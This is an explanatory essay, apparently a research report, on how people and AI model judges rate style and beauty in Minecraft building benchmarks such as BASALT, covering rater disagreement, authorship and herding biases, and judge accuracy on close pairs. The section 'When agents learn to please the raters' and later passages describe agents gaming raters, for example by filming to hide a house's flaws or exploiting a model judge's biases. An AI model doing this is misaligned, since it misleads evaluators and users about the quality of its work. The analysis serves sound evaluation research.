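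Two people can therefore disagree at either step. Suppose both notice that a building has a lot of glass. If one finds glass friendly and the other finds it cold, they disagree about the building's friendliness, even if both like friendly buildings. Or both may find the building friendly, but only one of them cares about that. Gifford and colleagues found that architects and laypeople interpreted the physical features differently, which apparently led them to see different properties and so to judge the buildings' beauty differently.

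The links between particular features and properties are less certain. There were more features than buildings, and testing 59 features against six properties would give 354 correlations for each group. About 18 of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. An earlier paper from the same research, *Decoding modern architecture* (2000), also scored 59 features of 42 buildings. These were probably the same buildings, in which case the two papers aren't independent evidence.

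Architects also find it hard to set their own views aside. Brown and Gifford (2001), in *Architects Predict Lay Evaluations of Large Contemporary Buildings*, asked architects to predict what the public would think of such buildings. The results suggest that the architects predicted inaccurately because they kept using their own idea of properties such as friendliness. The most accurate architects were those whose own evaluations related to the properties in much the same way as laypeople's did.

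People in these experiments judged how good a building was, not how well it matched its neighbours, so the results are only indirect evidence about matching a style. They do suggest that pointing to visible features may not settle an argument. The architect and the player may both see that the new house has a dome, but if the dome makes the house look playful to one and pompous to the other, they can still disagree about whether it belongs in a modest village.

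People can also agree that a building fits while meaning different things by "fit". Members of the public and the commissioners who review building designs tend to reach similar verdicts about compatibility, though they often think about it quite differently. This may not matter to an organiser who wants only a verdict, but an agent trained on those verdicts could learn one group's reasons and then fail on a house where the two groups' reasons lead to opposite verdicts.

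### Asking people which buildings match

Researchers can study style without defining it by showing people three items and asking which two match best. Raters don't need a numerical scale, just as when they choose the better of two attempts, but the agreement expected by chance is different. Two people choosing at random will agree a third of the time when there are three possible pairs, and half the time when there are two attempts. Agreement of 70% therefore gives a kappa of 0.55 for the three-item task and 0.40 for the two-item task.

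The choice still depends on which features people notice. Take a sandstone house with a flat roof, a sandstone house with a dome and a spruce house with a flat roof. Someone who looks at materials will pair the two sandstone houses, and someone who looks at roofs will pair the two flat-roofed ones. The village task would work better if raters saw the village and two new houses, and were asked which new house belongs there. This would at least give everyone the same point of comparison.

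Researchers can also let people choose their own criteria for grouping buildings. In *Conflicting interpretations of architecture*, Hubbard (1996) asked planners, planning students and members of the public to sort 15 examples of contemporary architecture this way. For *Re-Using Old Building Facades*, 73 people in a public square did the same with six photographs of old and new buildings around the square, including one of an old facade that architects had kept as part of a new building. Many of their comments were about windows, age and roof lines.

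Windows and roof lines would be easy to add to a list of criteria for Minecraft houses. Age would be harder, because people infer it from clues such as worn stone. In a BASALT video, the game may have generated the whole village moments before the agent appeared, but a rater might still think the village looks ancient and mark down a house for looking new.

Abu-Obeid, Malkawi and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive-Mathematical Approaches for Evaluating Architectural Contextual Fit*, tested two explanations of how people judge whether a building fits its surroundings. In the first, people compare the new building with a prototype, which is their idea of the typical building in that place. In the second, they keep a rough count of the features they have seen and prefer a new building that shares many of them.

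These explanations can give different answers. Suppose a village has three houses with walls 3 blocks high and three with walls 7 blocks high. If the prototype is an average of the six, its walls are 5 blocks high. A new house with walls 5 blocks high would match the prototype, even though no existing house has walls of that height. A new house with walls 3 blocks high would match half the existing houses but be further from the prototype.

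Abu-Obeid and colleagues had 12 people rank artificial architectural patterns, and used the rankings to calculate how different the patterns looked to people. They then arranged patterns into three groups that stood for existing surroundings, and 56 students ranked 15 patterns by how well they fitted each group. Both the distance from the prototype and the number of shared features explained an important part of the students' rankings. Which explained more depended on the make-up of the surroundings.

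This is the best evidence here that people's sense of fit follows rules that a researcher can write down. But it comes from students looking at simple patterns, and real houses have many more features for people to weigh differently. The method also still needs raters, because the distances came from human judgements.

None of these studies asked the same people about both style and beauty and compared how far they agreed on each. Sun and colleagues came closest. Their raters agreed slightly more about which scene matched a description than about layout or detail. Researchers could make the comparison by showing several people the same pairs of finished houses and asking BASALT's separate questions about style and looks. They should include pairs in which the uglier house matches the style better, since otherwise raters could give the same answer to both questions without thinking about style.

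### The parts of a style that a program can check

Materials are the easiest part to check. Suppose the village houses consist of 70% sandstone, 20% smooth sandstone and 10% terracotta, and the new house of 60%, 10% and 30%. Adding up the smaller percentage for each material gives an overlap of 60 + 10 + 10 = 80%. A program could also check whether the new house's height and floor area fall within the village's range, and whether it has a flat roof and a door facing the path.

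Exact copying is just as easy to detect. A program can line up the new house with each existing one and count the identical blocks in the same positions, so a perfect copy scores 100%. The organisers would then have to decide what score counts as a slight deviation. If they allowed up to 90%, an agent could copy a house and change one block in ten where nobody would look, such as under the floor. An agent could also cheat the material check, because a heap of blocks in the right proportions would get full marks.

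Some recent building generators separate correctness from style. *ProxyBuild* (Tang, Li and Fan, 2026) describes a system that starts from a plain building shell and a written description. It works out which surfaces should become walls, windows or roofs, then picks suitable parts from a library. Strict rules govern where the parts go. For example, a window must lie entirely inside the surface that holds it, and parts that touch the ground must line up with the foundation. The system has no strict rule for style. It scores how well each part's label matches the description and combines that score with scores for size and adjustability.

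That score depends on someone having described the style correctly. A part labelled "desert" may fit the word and still look wrong beside the five houses in a particular village. To add a house there, the system would need a description precise enough to capture what those houses have in common, and the two raters have already shown that people could write different descriptions.

Software projects divide the work in a similar way when someone submits code that an AI model wrote. Automatic tools check spacing, naming patterns and other written conventions, while a maintainer, who decides which changes enter the project, judges whether the code fits in other ways. Suppose a project's functions report errors by returning an error code, but the model's change interrupts the program instead. Even if the change works perfectly, one maintainer may reject it because other programmers would have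 to handle errors in two ways. Another may accept it because they want the whole project to move to the new method. Both maintainers recognize the convention but disagree about whether to keep it.

Organisers can reduce such disagreements by deciding in advance which features must match and how many may change. If BASALT's instructions had required flat roofs and allowed extra storeys, Rater B would have had to accept that the domed house broke the rules. But such rules don't determine which permitted change is best. If the instructions allowed one change of any kind, the dome and the second storey would both comply, and choosing between them would be as much a matter of taste as choosing between two waterfalls.

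## Whether consistent raters are measuring the right thing

Clear rules about roofs and storeys should make raters agree more often, which raises kappa and alpha. But both scores also rise when the same irrelevant thing sways all the raters, such as a rumour that a famous builder made one of the houses.

Bias is hard to define in matters of taste. If most people like tall waterfalls, height may simply be part of what they find beautiful. A practical test is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the name on the work or its place on the screen, and see whether the verdict changes. Somebody still has to decide what shouldn't matter. An art buyer may reasonably care who painted a picture, but the builder's name shouldn't affect the score in a contest of building skill.

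### Why more raters don't remove a shared bias

Suppose raters score waterfall A half a point higher than waterfall B on average when they don't know who made either. The gap between the two scores varies between raters, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Then a caption says that an expert player made B, and every rater gives B an extra point. The table shows how often a panel's average would favour A.

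| Raters | Without the caption | With the caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 25 | 89% | 11% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

The differences between individuals cancel out as the panel grows. The standard deviation of the panel's average gap is 2 / √n, which is 0.4 for 25 raters and 0.2 for 100. The extra point for B doesn't shrink, so a larger panel picks the wrong waterfall more reliably. A second panel that saw the same caption would confirm the result.

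AI models that judge text can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were wrong on 9.1% of the items on which they all agreed. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

Trying to reduce noise in ratings can give raters a shared bias. In their 2021 plan for BASALT, Shah and colleagues proposed first showing raters example attempts marked by quality, so that their judgements would vary less. If one of the good examples had a tall waterfall, every rater could learn to look for height.

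### Beliefs about who made the work

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) tested how much an author's name affects judgements of style. They used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own versions. Then 556 people chose which of two passages better matched a named style, such as Cockney or science fiction.

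| Labels on the passages | Share choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

The labels moved the result by 6 to 8 points in either direction, enough to turn a small lead for GPT-4 into a rough tie.

One of the styles was a lipogram, here a text without the letter "e", but GPT-4's attempt used the letter nine times. Six of 33 people chose this version when it was falsely labeled as human-written, compared with 12 of 31 when it was labeled correctly. People may be less influenced by labels when they can check a rule for themselves, though the groups were too small to establish this.

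Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* describes 16 experiments with about 27,000 people, who rated the same writing 6.2% lower on average when they learned that AI was involved. The researchers tried presenting the AI as more human and describing the work as a collaboration, but nothing they tried reliably reduced the penalty. For visual art, the meta-analysis *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025) found that this bias had a small effect on sensory and emotional responses and a moderate one on judgements of meaning. The results varied widely between studies, so they are a poor guide to how large the penalty would be for Minecraft houses.

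The experiment with Queneau's styles suggests that hiding the maker's name remedies this, because the unlabelled result fell between the two labelled ones. But people who see no label may still guess who made something, and their guesses seem to be tied to what they like.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, studied this link using an online test in which over 11,000 people judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, then named their favourite. The analysis covers 453,865 judgements by the 9,152 people who had also judged their favourite. They said a human had made their favourite 76.6% of the time, while people with a different favourite said so about the same pictures only 54.6% of the time.

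Some people call most pictures human-made, and some pictures look human-made to almost everyone. Chen, Zhu and Zheng adjusted for both. For example, if someone says "human" 10 percentage points more often than average, and 60% of people say it about a certain picture, we would expect that person to say it about that picture 70% of the time. People called their favourites human-made 22.1 points more often than expected. The gap was positive for all 50 pictures and almost the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4). People who had seen none of the pictures before showed the same effect, so recognising famous paintings can't explain it.

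Even among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and 80% of those who did believed a human had made it.

The study doesn't show which judgement influences the other. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a human made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a human made it. Participants chose their favourite after judging whether a human made each picture, so the first explanation is possible. In an older experiment that the paper reanalyses, 230 people rated each of ten poems before guessing who wrote it. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say "human". That order fits the second explanation better, but people may have begun to suspect who the author was while reading.

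Liking was a bad clue in any case, since participants rated the AI poems higher, at 5.30 against 4.18 for the human ones.

BASALT asked raters which player seemed more human-like, but some of them may have chosen the player whose waterfall they preferred. GDMC's scale has a similar weakness. A score of 5 means the judge can't tell whether a human or a program built the settlement, and a judge may find a settlement more human just because they like it.

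In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (Gajewska, 2025), 46 students rated four unlabelled pictures, two by AI and two by humans, from 1 to 5. The paper reports nearly equal averages of 3.3 for AI and 3.2 for humans, although its scores for the individual pictures average 3.45 and 3.05. The individual pictures differed far more, with one AI picture scoring 3.9 against 2.7 for its human counterpart, and the other scoring 3.0 against 3.4. Four pictures are too few to show whether AI art in general is as attractive as human art. The students also knew the aims of the study, so they may have been guessing which pictures were made by AI as they rated them.

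Hiding who built a house is harder when raters watch an agent at work, since a jerky camera or a long pause facing a wall can reveal that it is a program. Organisers could instead show still pictures of the finished house, then ask raters who they thought had built it. If ratings match these guesses even when the guesses are wrong, raters may be judging the supposed builder rather than the house, though their opinion of the house may instead have shaped their guess.

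### Votes that other raters can see

A rater who can see earlier votes may follow them. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social influence bias* (2013) on a news site where readers voted comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 comments an artificial first vote, so better writing couldn't explain the results.

After a false up-vote, the next reader was 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and its final score was 25% higher on average. False down-votes had no lasting effect overall, because other readers corrected them. MIT News reports that the herding appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not of economics, IT, "fun" or general news. It is hard to predict from this list whether people would herd when judging waterfalls.

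At least part of the effect was a change of opinion. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), Taylor explains that the same groups of users voted differently after seeing the false vote, and that the team found little sign that an up-vote attracted readers who vote generously.

Urano, Marjieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Social Information and Presentation Interface on Aesthetic Evaluations*, had people rate 100 abstract paintings from one to five stars. The correlation between people's own ratings and the average of earlier ratings was 0.31 among those who saw that average, but only 0.04 among those who didn't. Most of the agreement in the first group came from seeing the average, but someone who looked only at that group would mistake it for shared taste in abstract art.

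Seven of the 21 people who saw the averages said they had ignored them completely. But their ratings followed the averages as closely as everyone else's, so telling raters to ignore earlier votes probably won't help. Social influence also easily shifted judges' opinions of a web interface in a randomised experiment by Daniel Soper, an information systems researcher.

Early votes can matter for a long time. Lederrey (2018), in *When Sheep Shop*, found that the first rating of a beer still had a noticeable effect after 20 or more others. Whether enough votes eventually correct the average depends on who follows the crowd, according to a mathematical model by Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*. Each person's public rating is a mixture of their own opinion and the average on display:

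public rating = λ × displayed average + (1 − λ) × own opinion

The weight λ runs from 0, for someone who ignores the average, to 1, for someone who copies it. If λ is unrelated to people's opinions, the average ends up where it would have been without any influence. Otherwise, the average can stay wrong however many people vote.

Suppose half the players would give a waterfall 9 and the other half would give it 5, so the true average is 7. If the enthusiasts ignore the displayed average and the others move halfway towards it, the average settles at about 7.67, with the enthusiasts giving 9 and the others 6.33. If both groups moved halfway, it would settle at 7. When opinion is polarised, the model can have two possible end points, and the first few raters determine which one the average reaches.

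Herding can still lead to a good decision. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 198,275 votes, with written reasons, from elections of Wikipedia administrators. Later voters gave less evidence and more often just endorsed what others had said. But elections with more of these endorsements didn't produce worse administrators by any of the study's measures. The large majorities made it look as if more people had checked the candidates than really had. Likewise, a waterfall that wins by 90 votes to 10 may be a good choice even if only the first 20 voters looked at it properly.

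A website can easily fix this by hiding the votes until a person has answered. It also helps that MC-Bench hides the models' names, because voters who have seen the ranking can't easily tell which build came from the top-ranked model.

### Position on the screen and choice of view

Raters also respond to an option's position. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025), reviewers who picked the space photographs most similar to a reference image favoured those near the start of each row, although the order was random. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), people comparing two AI responses favoured the second by 5.1 percentage points, though stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

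Organisers can balance the positions of the videos, but they can't subtract a standard correction because the direction of the bias can differ from task to task. If house A would win 60% of comparisons without any bias, and raters favour the right-hand video by 5 points, A wins 65% on the right and 55% on the left. Showing it equally often on each side gives an average of 60%. Random placement does nearly the same over many comparisons, but with only a few, one house may appear on the favoured side more often.

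Showing works together can also raise agreement. Urano and colleagues compared people who saw ten paintings at once with people who saw them one at a time, without showing either group any earlier ratings. Individual ratings matched the earlier averages better when the paintings appeared together, with correlations of 0.13 against 0.04 in one experiment and 0.24 against 0.14 in another. People may judge more carefully when they can compare. But each painting always appeared with the same nine others, so a dull painting could have made the others in its set look better to everyone.

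The choice of view is a harder problem because the agent controls the camera in BASALT. Finding a good viewpoint is part of the waterfall task, so an agent deserves credit for it. In the house task, controlling the camera is closer to a source of bias, because an agent could stand where a tree hides the house's worst wall, and every rater would miss the same fault.

Organisers could save the finished world and film every house from the same positions, or let raters walk around it, as GDMC's judges do. Jung and colleagues similarly made raters view a whole web page before voting, so that a page couldn't win on an attractive top section alone. They didn't test whether this changed the ranking. A contest could test the effect of standard views by showing them to some raters and the agents' own videos to others, then counting how many verdicts differ.

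### When agents learn to please the raters

Shah and colleagues accepted that BASALT's entrants would aim at whatever the raters rewarded, and planned the public leaderboard partly so that teams could learn how people judged. This treats every team alike, but it also encourages teams to exploit the raters' habits. That matters more outside a contest, where a player has to use the house rather than just watch a video of it.

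A bias that barely matters when raters compare a few ordinary attempts can matter much more when an agent is trying to score highly. Suppose a rating is the sum of how good a house is and how flatteringly the agent films it, and that both vary equally and independently between attempts. The agent makes 100 attempts and keeps the one with the highest rating.

On average, the best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If filming affects the scores as much as the house itself does, the top-scoring of 100 houses will be only about 1.8 standard deviations better than the average house. If every house is filmed from the same camera positions, the top-scoring one will be about 2.5 better. Hiring more raters would not close this gap, because they would all see the same flattering videos.

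Training can also exaggerate a real preference. Suppose people like waterfalls best at 30 blocks high, but they only compare ones between 5 and 20 blocks. The taller one wins each time, and a program trained on these answers may learn that taller is always better. An agent that follows this program will then build as high as the game allows. The raters answered correctly, but the waterfalls they compared covered too small a range of heights.

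Choosing by majority preference can also make an agent's work uniform. Suppose 60% of people always prefer tall waterfalls and 40% always prefer broad ones. One agent always builds tall waterfalls, while another builds each kind half the time, and their waterfalls are otherwise equally good. Compared with the first agent, the varied agent wins 50% of the time when it builds a tall waterfall and 40% when it builds a broad one, or 45% overall. Training on these results would push it towards building tall waterfalls every time.

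Uniform work doesn't always come from pleasing raters, though. In their 2025 comparison of website builders, Jung and colleagues noticed that the weaker tools reused generic blue buttons and repetitive grids of cards, while the top tools had more distinctive lettering and colours. Professionals preferred the less generic tools, although the weaker tools' sites had other faults too. Jung and colleagues suggest causes for the sameness such as template libraries and the way each tool handles a brief, and don't link it to training on people's preferences.

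The right safeguard depends on what has gone wrong. Having raters compare the agent's latest work would correct the mistake about height, because they would choose a 30-block waterfall over a 100-block one. Developers can also penalise an agent during training for moving too far from its original behaviour. This limits exaggeration but may also prevent some improvements.

To discourage uniformity, raters could see several works by each agent together, much as GDMC's judges see three settlements by each program.

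None of this would expose a flaw that never shows in the videos. To find one, the organisers need information from outside the rating process, such as whether players who move into the house still use it a month later.

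## Whether a model can stand in for human raters

Most safeguards against bias, such as repeating questions or having raters compare an agent's latest work, need more human answers, which are slow and expensive to collect. A developer training an agent could need far more answers than BASALT's organisers collected. Many benchmarks from 2026 therefore use a model judge, an AI model that picks the better of two attempts or answers questions about one. Researchers then have people judge a sample of the same work and compare their answers with the model's.

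### Two early attempts in Minecraft

In 2022, Fan, Wang and colleagues released MineDojo, a large set of Minecraft tasks that included creative ones with no programmed score. To score these, they trained a model on YouTube videos of people playing the game and describing what they are doing. The model estimates how well a short clip matches a written description. On four tasks, including finding an ocean and digging a hole, its judgments of whether an agent had succeeded nearly always agreed with human labels.

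But whether there is a hole in the ground is close to a matter of fact. A model that has learned which words go with which scenes may recognise a waterfall but be unable to tell a beautiful one from a dull one, and these four tasks didn't test whether it could.

NotYourRL, the team that came third in BASALT in 2021, trained a reward model, a model judge whose scores an agent learns to raise. The reward model predicted the team's preference labels more than 80% of the time, but the agent didn't visibly improve.

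The team generated the labels automatically rather than collecting them from people, so the 80% measures agreement with a labelling rule and is little evidence of agreement with human taste. Suppose a rule always prefers a human player's recording to an agent's. A reward model could predict those labels by detecting smooth camera movement, but learning to move the camera smoothly would not teach an agent to build a house. Even a reward model that matches human taste might not help, because the agent still has to find the actions that earn a high score.

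### Agreeing on the ranking and agreeing on single pairs

To test a model judge, researchers try its instructions on a small set of work and revise them where the model's answers differ from people's. Then, without changing the instructions further, they have both the model and people judge new work. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AesCode*, developed a model judge for slides, posters and dashboards in this way. They revised its questions on 50 design briefs until its rankings matched the annotators' more than 90% of the time, then applied it unchanged to 300 other briefs. The 90% figure alone would prove little, because they had adjusted the questions to reach it.

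Researchers can compare a model's answers with people's answers in two ways. Ranking-level agreement is whether both sets of answers put the agents in the same order. Pair-level agreement is how often the model and a person choose the same attempt from a pair.

Suppose agents A and B each build one house in each of 100 villages. A person and a model both compare the two houses in each village.

| | Model prefers A's house | Model prefers B's house | Total |
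|---|---|---|---|
| Person prefers A's house | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Person prefers B's house | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Both raters prefer A's house in 60 villages, so both rank A first, and a Bradley–Terry model would give the same gap in strength for each. But they choose the same house in only 52 villages, exactly the number expected by chance, so kappa is 0.

This could happen if the person cares about proportions and the model favours large houses. If A is somewhat better at both, A wins with either rater, though the person and the model may pick different houses in any given village.

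The kind of agreement that matters depends on how the model judge is used. A researcher who wants to know whether one agent is better than another can accept many wrong judgments about single pairs of outputs, as long as the errors cancel out. An agent that builds two houses and uses a model judge to choose which to keep needs the right answer about that pair. Training also depends on accurate individual judgments, because the agent learns from the score of each attempt.

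### Ranking Lego designers

In *BrickBench* (Kulits, Xu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents designed Lego models from written descriptions, using a digital library of real parts. An AI judge saw four pictures of each of two designs and picked the better one, then judged the pair again in the opposite order. It was told to compare how well the designs used their pieces, by the standard of an official set, and to ignore their subject and appeal, so it was judging craftsmanship more than beauty.

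To check the model against human raters, 102 people from the online platform Prolific each compared 40 pairs of designs, giving 4,080 judgements, or about 113 for each of the 36 possible pairings of nine agents. The rankings based on people's answers and on the model's answers had the same order for 34 of the 36 pairings. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, is therefore (34 − 2) / 36, or 0.89.

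Kulits and colleagues don't report how often the model and a person chose the same design from a pair, or how often two people did. They say the model was more decisive than the raters, so they rescaled the ratings to compare them.

The agents also differed so much that ranking them was a fairly easy test. When some agents are better than others at nearly everything, many crude measures will rank them roughly correctly. For example, the stronger agents tended to use more pieces. A program that only counted pieces would order 30 of the 36 pairs of agents the same way as the model judge's design ratings, based on the paper's average piece counts over all three types of task. Few people would trust that program to choose between two particular designs.

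A ranking of agents also doesn't show how they compare with people. In a separate test, five people familiar with Lego design saw a Lego model by an AI system next to one by a human designer, and had to say which one a person had made. They chose correctly in 323 of 360 comparisons, or 90%. They mistook GPT-6 Astra's models for human work most often, in 4 of 21 comparisons.

Kulits and colleagues treat this as a measure of design quality, but they asked raters who made each model, not which was better. The paired models had similar numbers of pieces but usually showed different subjects, so raters may have guessed who made some of them from the subject. The test also included two older, specialised generators, whose designs were far cruder than the agents'.

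### Agreement when there is something to match

*4DCodeBench* (Shen, Kovačič and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of agreement. In the benchmark, an agent watches a short video, such as one of bread tearing apart, and writes code that recreates the scene as a moving 3D model. Raters compared two recreations with the original video and chose the one closer to it in shape, layout and motion. They could also call the two about the same, which they did 10.5% of the time.

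The study collected 3,587 judgements from 76 people, covering 17 AI models. The rankings from people and from the model judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, correlated at 0.98. People and the judge agreed 89.3% of the time on 916 comparisons that both had judged (kappa 0.76). Two people agreed 92.1% of the time on 209 comparisons that several people had judged (kappa 0.82). With samples this small, chance alone could explain the difference of 2.8 percentage points.

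So the model was almost as good a substitute for a person as another person was. But everyone had the same video to compare the recreations with. In Peng and colleagues' data on app screens, where there was nothing to match, two designers agreed only 62.4% of the time. The 4DCodeBench result is therefore more encouraging for tasks like copying a house than for building a beautiful waterfall. Adding a house in the style of a village probably falls in between.

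### Close pairs

The average of 89.3% also hides a large difference between easy and hard comparisons. Shen and colleagues put the strengths from the Bradley–Terry model on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a competitor who is d points ahead should win with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The table compares the model judge with a baseline that always picks the higher-rated competitor without using the recreations. The last column comes from the formula, on the assumption that the gap describes people's choices.

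| Gap in rating | Model judge agrees with people | Always picking the higher-rated competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 points | Near chance | 50 to 57% |
| 132 points | 75% | 68% |
| 343 points | 90% | 88% |

When the competitors are 343 points apart, the model judge barely beats the simple alternative. Its lead is somewhat larger at 132 points, so it must be responding to something in the individual recreations, but within 50 points it is of little use on any one pair. The high overall agreement must therefore come largely from pairs of very unequal competitors.

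Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern when designs had no reference to match. Their model judge scores each design out of 100 by answering a checklist of about 36 yes-or-no questions. Some questions are nearly factual, such as whether any required sections overlap, while others call for taste, such as whether a designer taking over the page would keep its colours.

To compare the scores with human judgment, the researchers took five designs for each of 80 briefs and paired the designs within each brief, making 800 pairs. Three people judged each pair without seeing the brief or the scores. The researchers counted a choice of the higher-scoring design as agreement and a tie as half an agreement.

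| Gap between the two scores | Agreement with people's choices |
|---|---|
| Under 5 points | 66.7% |
| 5 to 15 points | 80.0% |
| 15 points or more | 93.8% |
| All pairs with unequal scores | 80.7% |

People also find close pairs hard to judge, so part of the fall is unavoidable, but the choice of measure matters too. In a separate study, Gao and colleagues tested the scores from Design2Code, an older benchmark that measures how closely a web page reproduces a target. When two pages had nearly equal scores, the scores agreed with people's choice of the more polished page only 44.7% of the time, slightly worse than chance. This suggests that closeness to a target is a poor substitute for people's judgment of looks once both pages are reasonably close to it.

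This becomes a bigger problem as agents improve. The top three agents in *BrickBench* have design ratings within 13 points of each other, and each rating has a margin of error of about 27. By the Elo formula, the first should beat the third about 52% of the time. The model judge can show that all three are well ahead of the rest, but not which of them designs best. Two of the three came out after the human study, so human raters have not compared them with the others.

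### How accurate a model judge could be

A model that gives one answer for everyone can't match every rater when raters disagree. If 75% of people prefer waterfall A to waterfall B, a model judge that picks A will disagree with a quarter of them. Models of individual raters can do better, but only if their input identifies the rater.

Agreement between people sets limits on the best possible accuracy. Suppose a share p of people, at least half, prefer the more popular attempt in a pair. Two people then agree with probability

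q = p² + (1 − p)²

and the best possible model judge is right with probability p. If every pair splits people equally unevenly, solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2q − 1)) / 2

If some pairs are more one-sided than others, the best possible accuracy is lower, but never below q. The next table applies this to three studies, treating every answer as a choice between two attempts.

| Study and task | Two people agree | Best possible accuracy |
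|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, app screens | 62.4% | 62 to 75% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues, professional work | 71% | 71 to 82% |
| Shen and colleagues, recreated videos | 92.1% | 92 to 96% |

A model judge that matched 70% of individual choices would be excellent for the app screens and poor for the recreated videos. An accuracy figure means little unless researchers also report how often people agree with each other on the same pairs.

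The table also shows that a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. A model that always gives the majority's answer will do so, because each person sometimes departs from the majority. So a model that agrees with people only as often as they agree with each other may still be missing some of the taste they share.

Comparing the model with the majority answer of several people removes some of the noise. Gao and colleagues did this for 150 of the checklist's yes-or-no answers, and the model matched the majority of three people 93.3% of the time. They don't report a kappa, so part of that agreement could come from most of the answers being the same.

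### When models agree with each other

Two model judges can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with human taste, so comparing them with each other can't replace comparing them with people, even though it would be cheaper. Kovalenko, Rusnak and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Projecting Beauty* when they tried to score the beauty of scanned churches and city streets. They used two existing models, NIMA, which was trained on ratings of photographs, and SAAN, which was trained on ratings of artworks. The models agreed almost perfectly about which parts of the buildings scored well, with a correlation of about 0.98.

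The researchers traced much of the near-perfect agreement between NIMA and SAAN to a shared step, in which the same program cut each picture into regions and each model then gave every region a single score. Both models also seem to respond to a region's brightness and contrast. The agreement couldn't have come from both models matching human taste, because on parts of photographs that people had rated, NIMA's scores correlated with the human ratings at up to 0.38, while SAAN's correlation was close to zero.

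Kovalenko and colleagues also trained new models to predict people's ratings of photographs. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the ratings of photographs that weren't in its training data. But the new models' scores for the buildings didn't match one another. Photographers' ratings depend on things like exposure and framing, which have little to do with whether a vault is beautiful. A model trained on holiday photographs could fail in the same way on pictures from Minecraft, where every surface is made of square blocks.

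A third method compared each part of a building with the phrase "beautiful object". At first, the scores from five models were only weakly correlated, with an average of 0.04. A model may link the word "decoration" with beauty more closely than it links the word "floor", so the researchers removed the influence of the part's name, and the average correlation rose to 0.35. The researchers treat the resulting scores as hypotheses because nobody has yet asked people to rate the scans.

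### What the pictures leave out

Even a model judge that matched people perfectly would miss the same flaws they do if both saw the same pictures. Kulits and colleagues ran two agents without their tools for detecting colliding parts and unstable structures. Only one of GPT-5.6 Luna's 300 designs was then physically valid, compared with all 300 when it had the tools. Yet its overall rating from the model judge rose by 62 points. Without having to make parts fit together, Luna produced designs that looked better and matched their descriptions just as well.

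People looking at those pictures might also have preferred the impossible designs. The remedy is to have a program check what it can, as BrickBench does for collisions and stability, and to keep that result separate from the rating.

*LMBuild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates looks from function for everyday objects such as desks and ovens. It scores each object on twelve measures, using geometric checks, simulated movement and model judgements. A version of Cube3D, a system that generates 3D shapes, got the highest score for aesthetics, 82.2 out of 100, but only 8.9 for including the parts the object needs and 3.8 for its joints and their movement. GPT-6 Astra scored 71.2 for aesthetics, and 45.3 and 41.7 on the other two. The comparison is a little unfair to Cube3D, which makes only shapes, so another program had to divide them into parts and add the joints. Still, an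 object with a high aesthetics score can fail to work, as an oven does if its door doesn't open.

### Combining model judges with people

BASALT's organisers think automated scoring should complement a final human evaluation, not replace it. Given the evidence on close pairs, a model could judge the first round of a contest, where the differences are large, and people could decide between the finalists.

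With 20 agents there are 190 pairings. BASALT's 3,049 usable answers from 2022, spread over four tasks, would give each pairing about four answers per task. If a model judge first picked the best five agents, only ten pairings would remain, and each would get about 76 answers per task. That would be enough to detect a preference of roughly 62% to 38%, but too few to separate agents that are nearly equal.

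The model judge may reject an agent that people would have liked. If it gives large houses higher scores, an agent that builds excellent small ones may never reach the human raters. Organisers could guard against this by also sending to the final round a few randomly chosen rejects and any agent whose score is close to the cut-off.

A final human evaluation is most valuable when an agent has trained on a model judge's answers, because the agent may have learned to exploit that judge's biases. Gao and colleagues trained AesCode-32B partly on another model's answers to questions about how its pages looked. They had people rate pages by AesCode-32B and GPT-5.5 for 80 briefs, on a scale from 1 to 7. AesCode-32B scored 0.15 points lower on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 lower to 0.03 higher. It had been 0.7 points out of 100 ahead on the automatic visual score, so the two models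 were nearly equal on both measures.

That is some evidence that AesCode-32B had not just learned to score well with the model judge. But training had raised its automatic score by 22 points, and people didn't rate the untrained version, so the human check can't show how much of that improvement they would have noticed.
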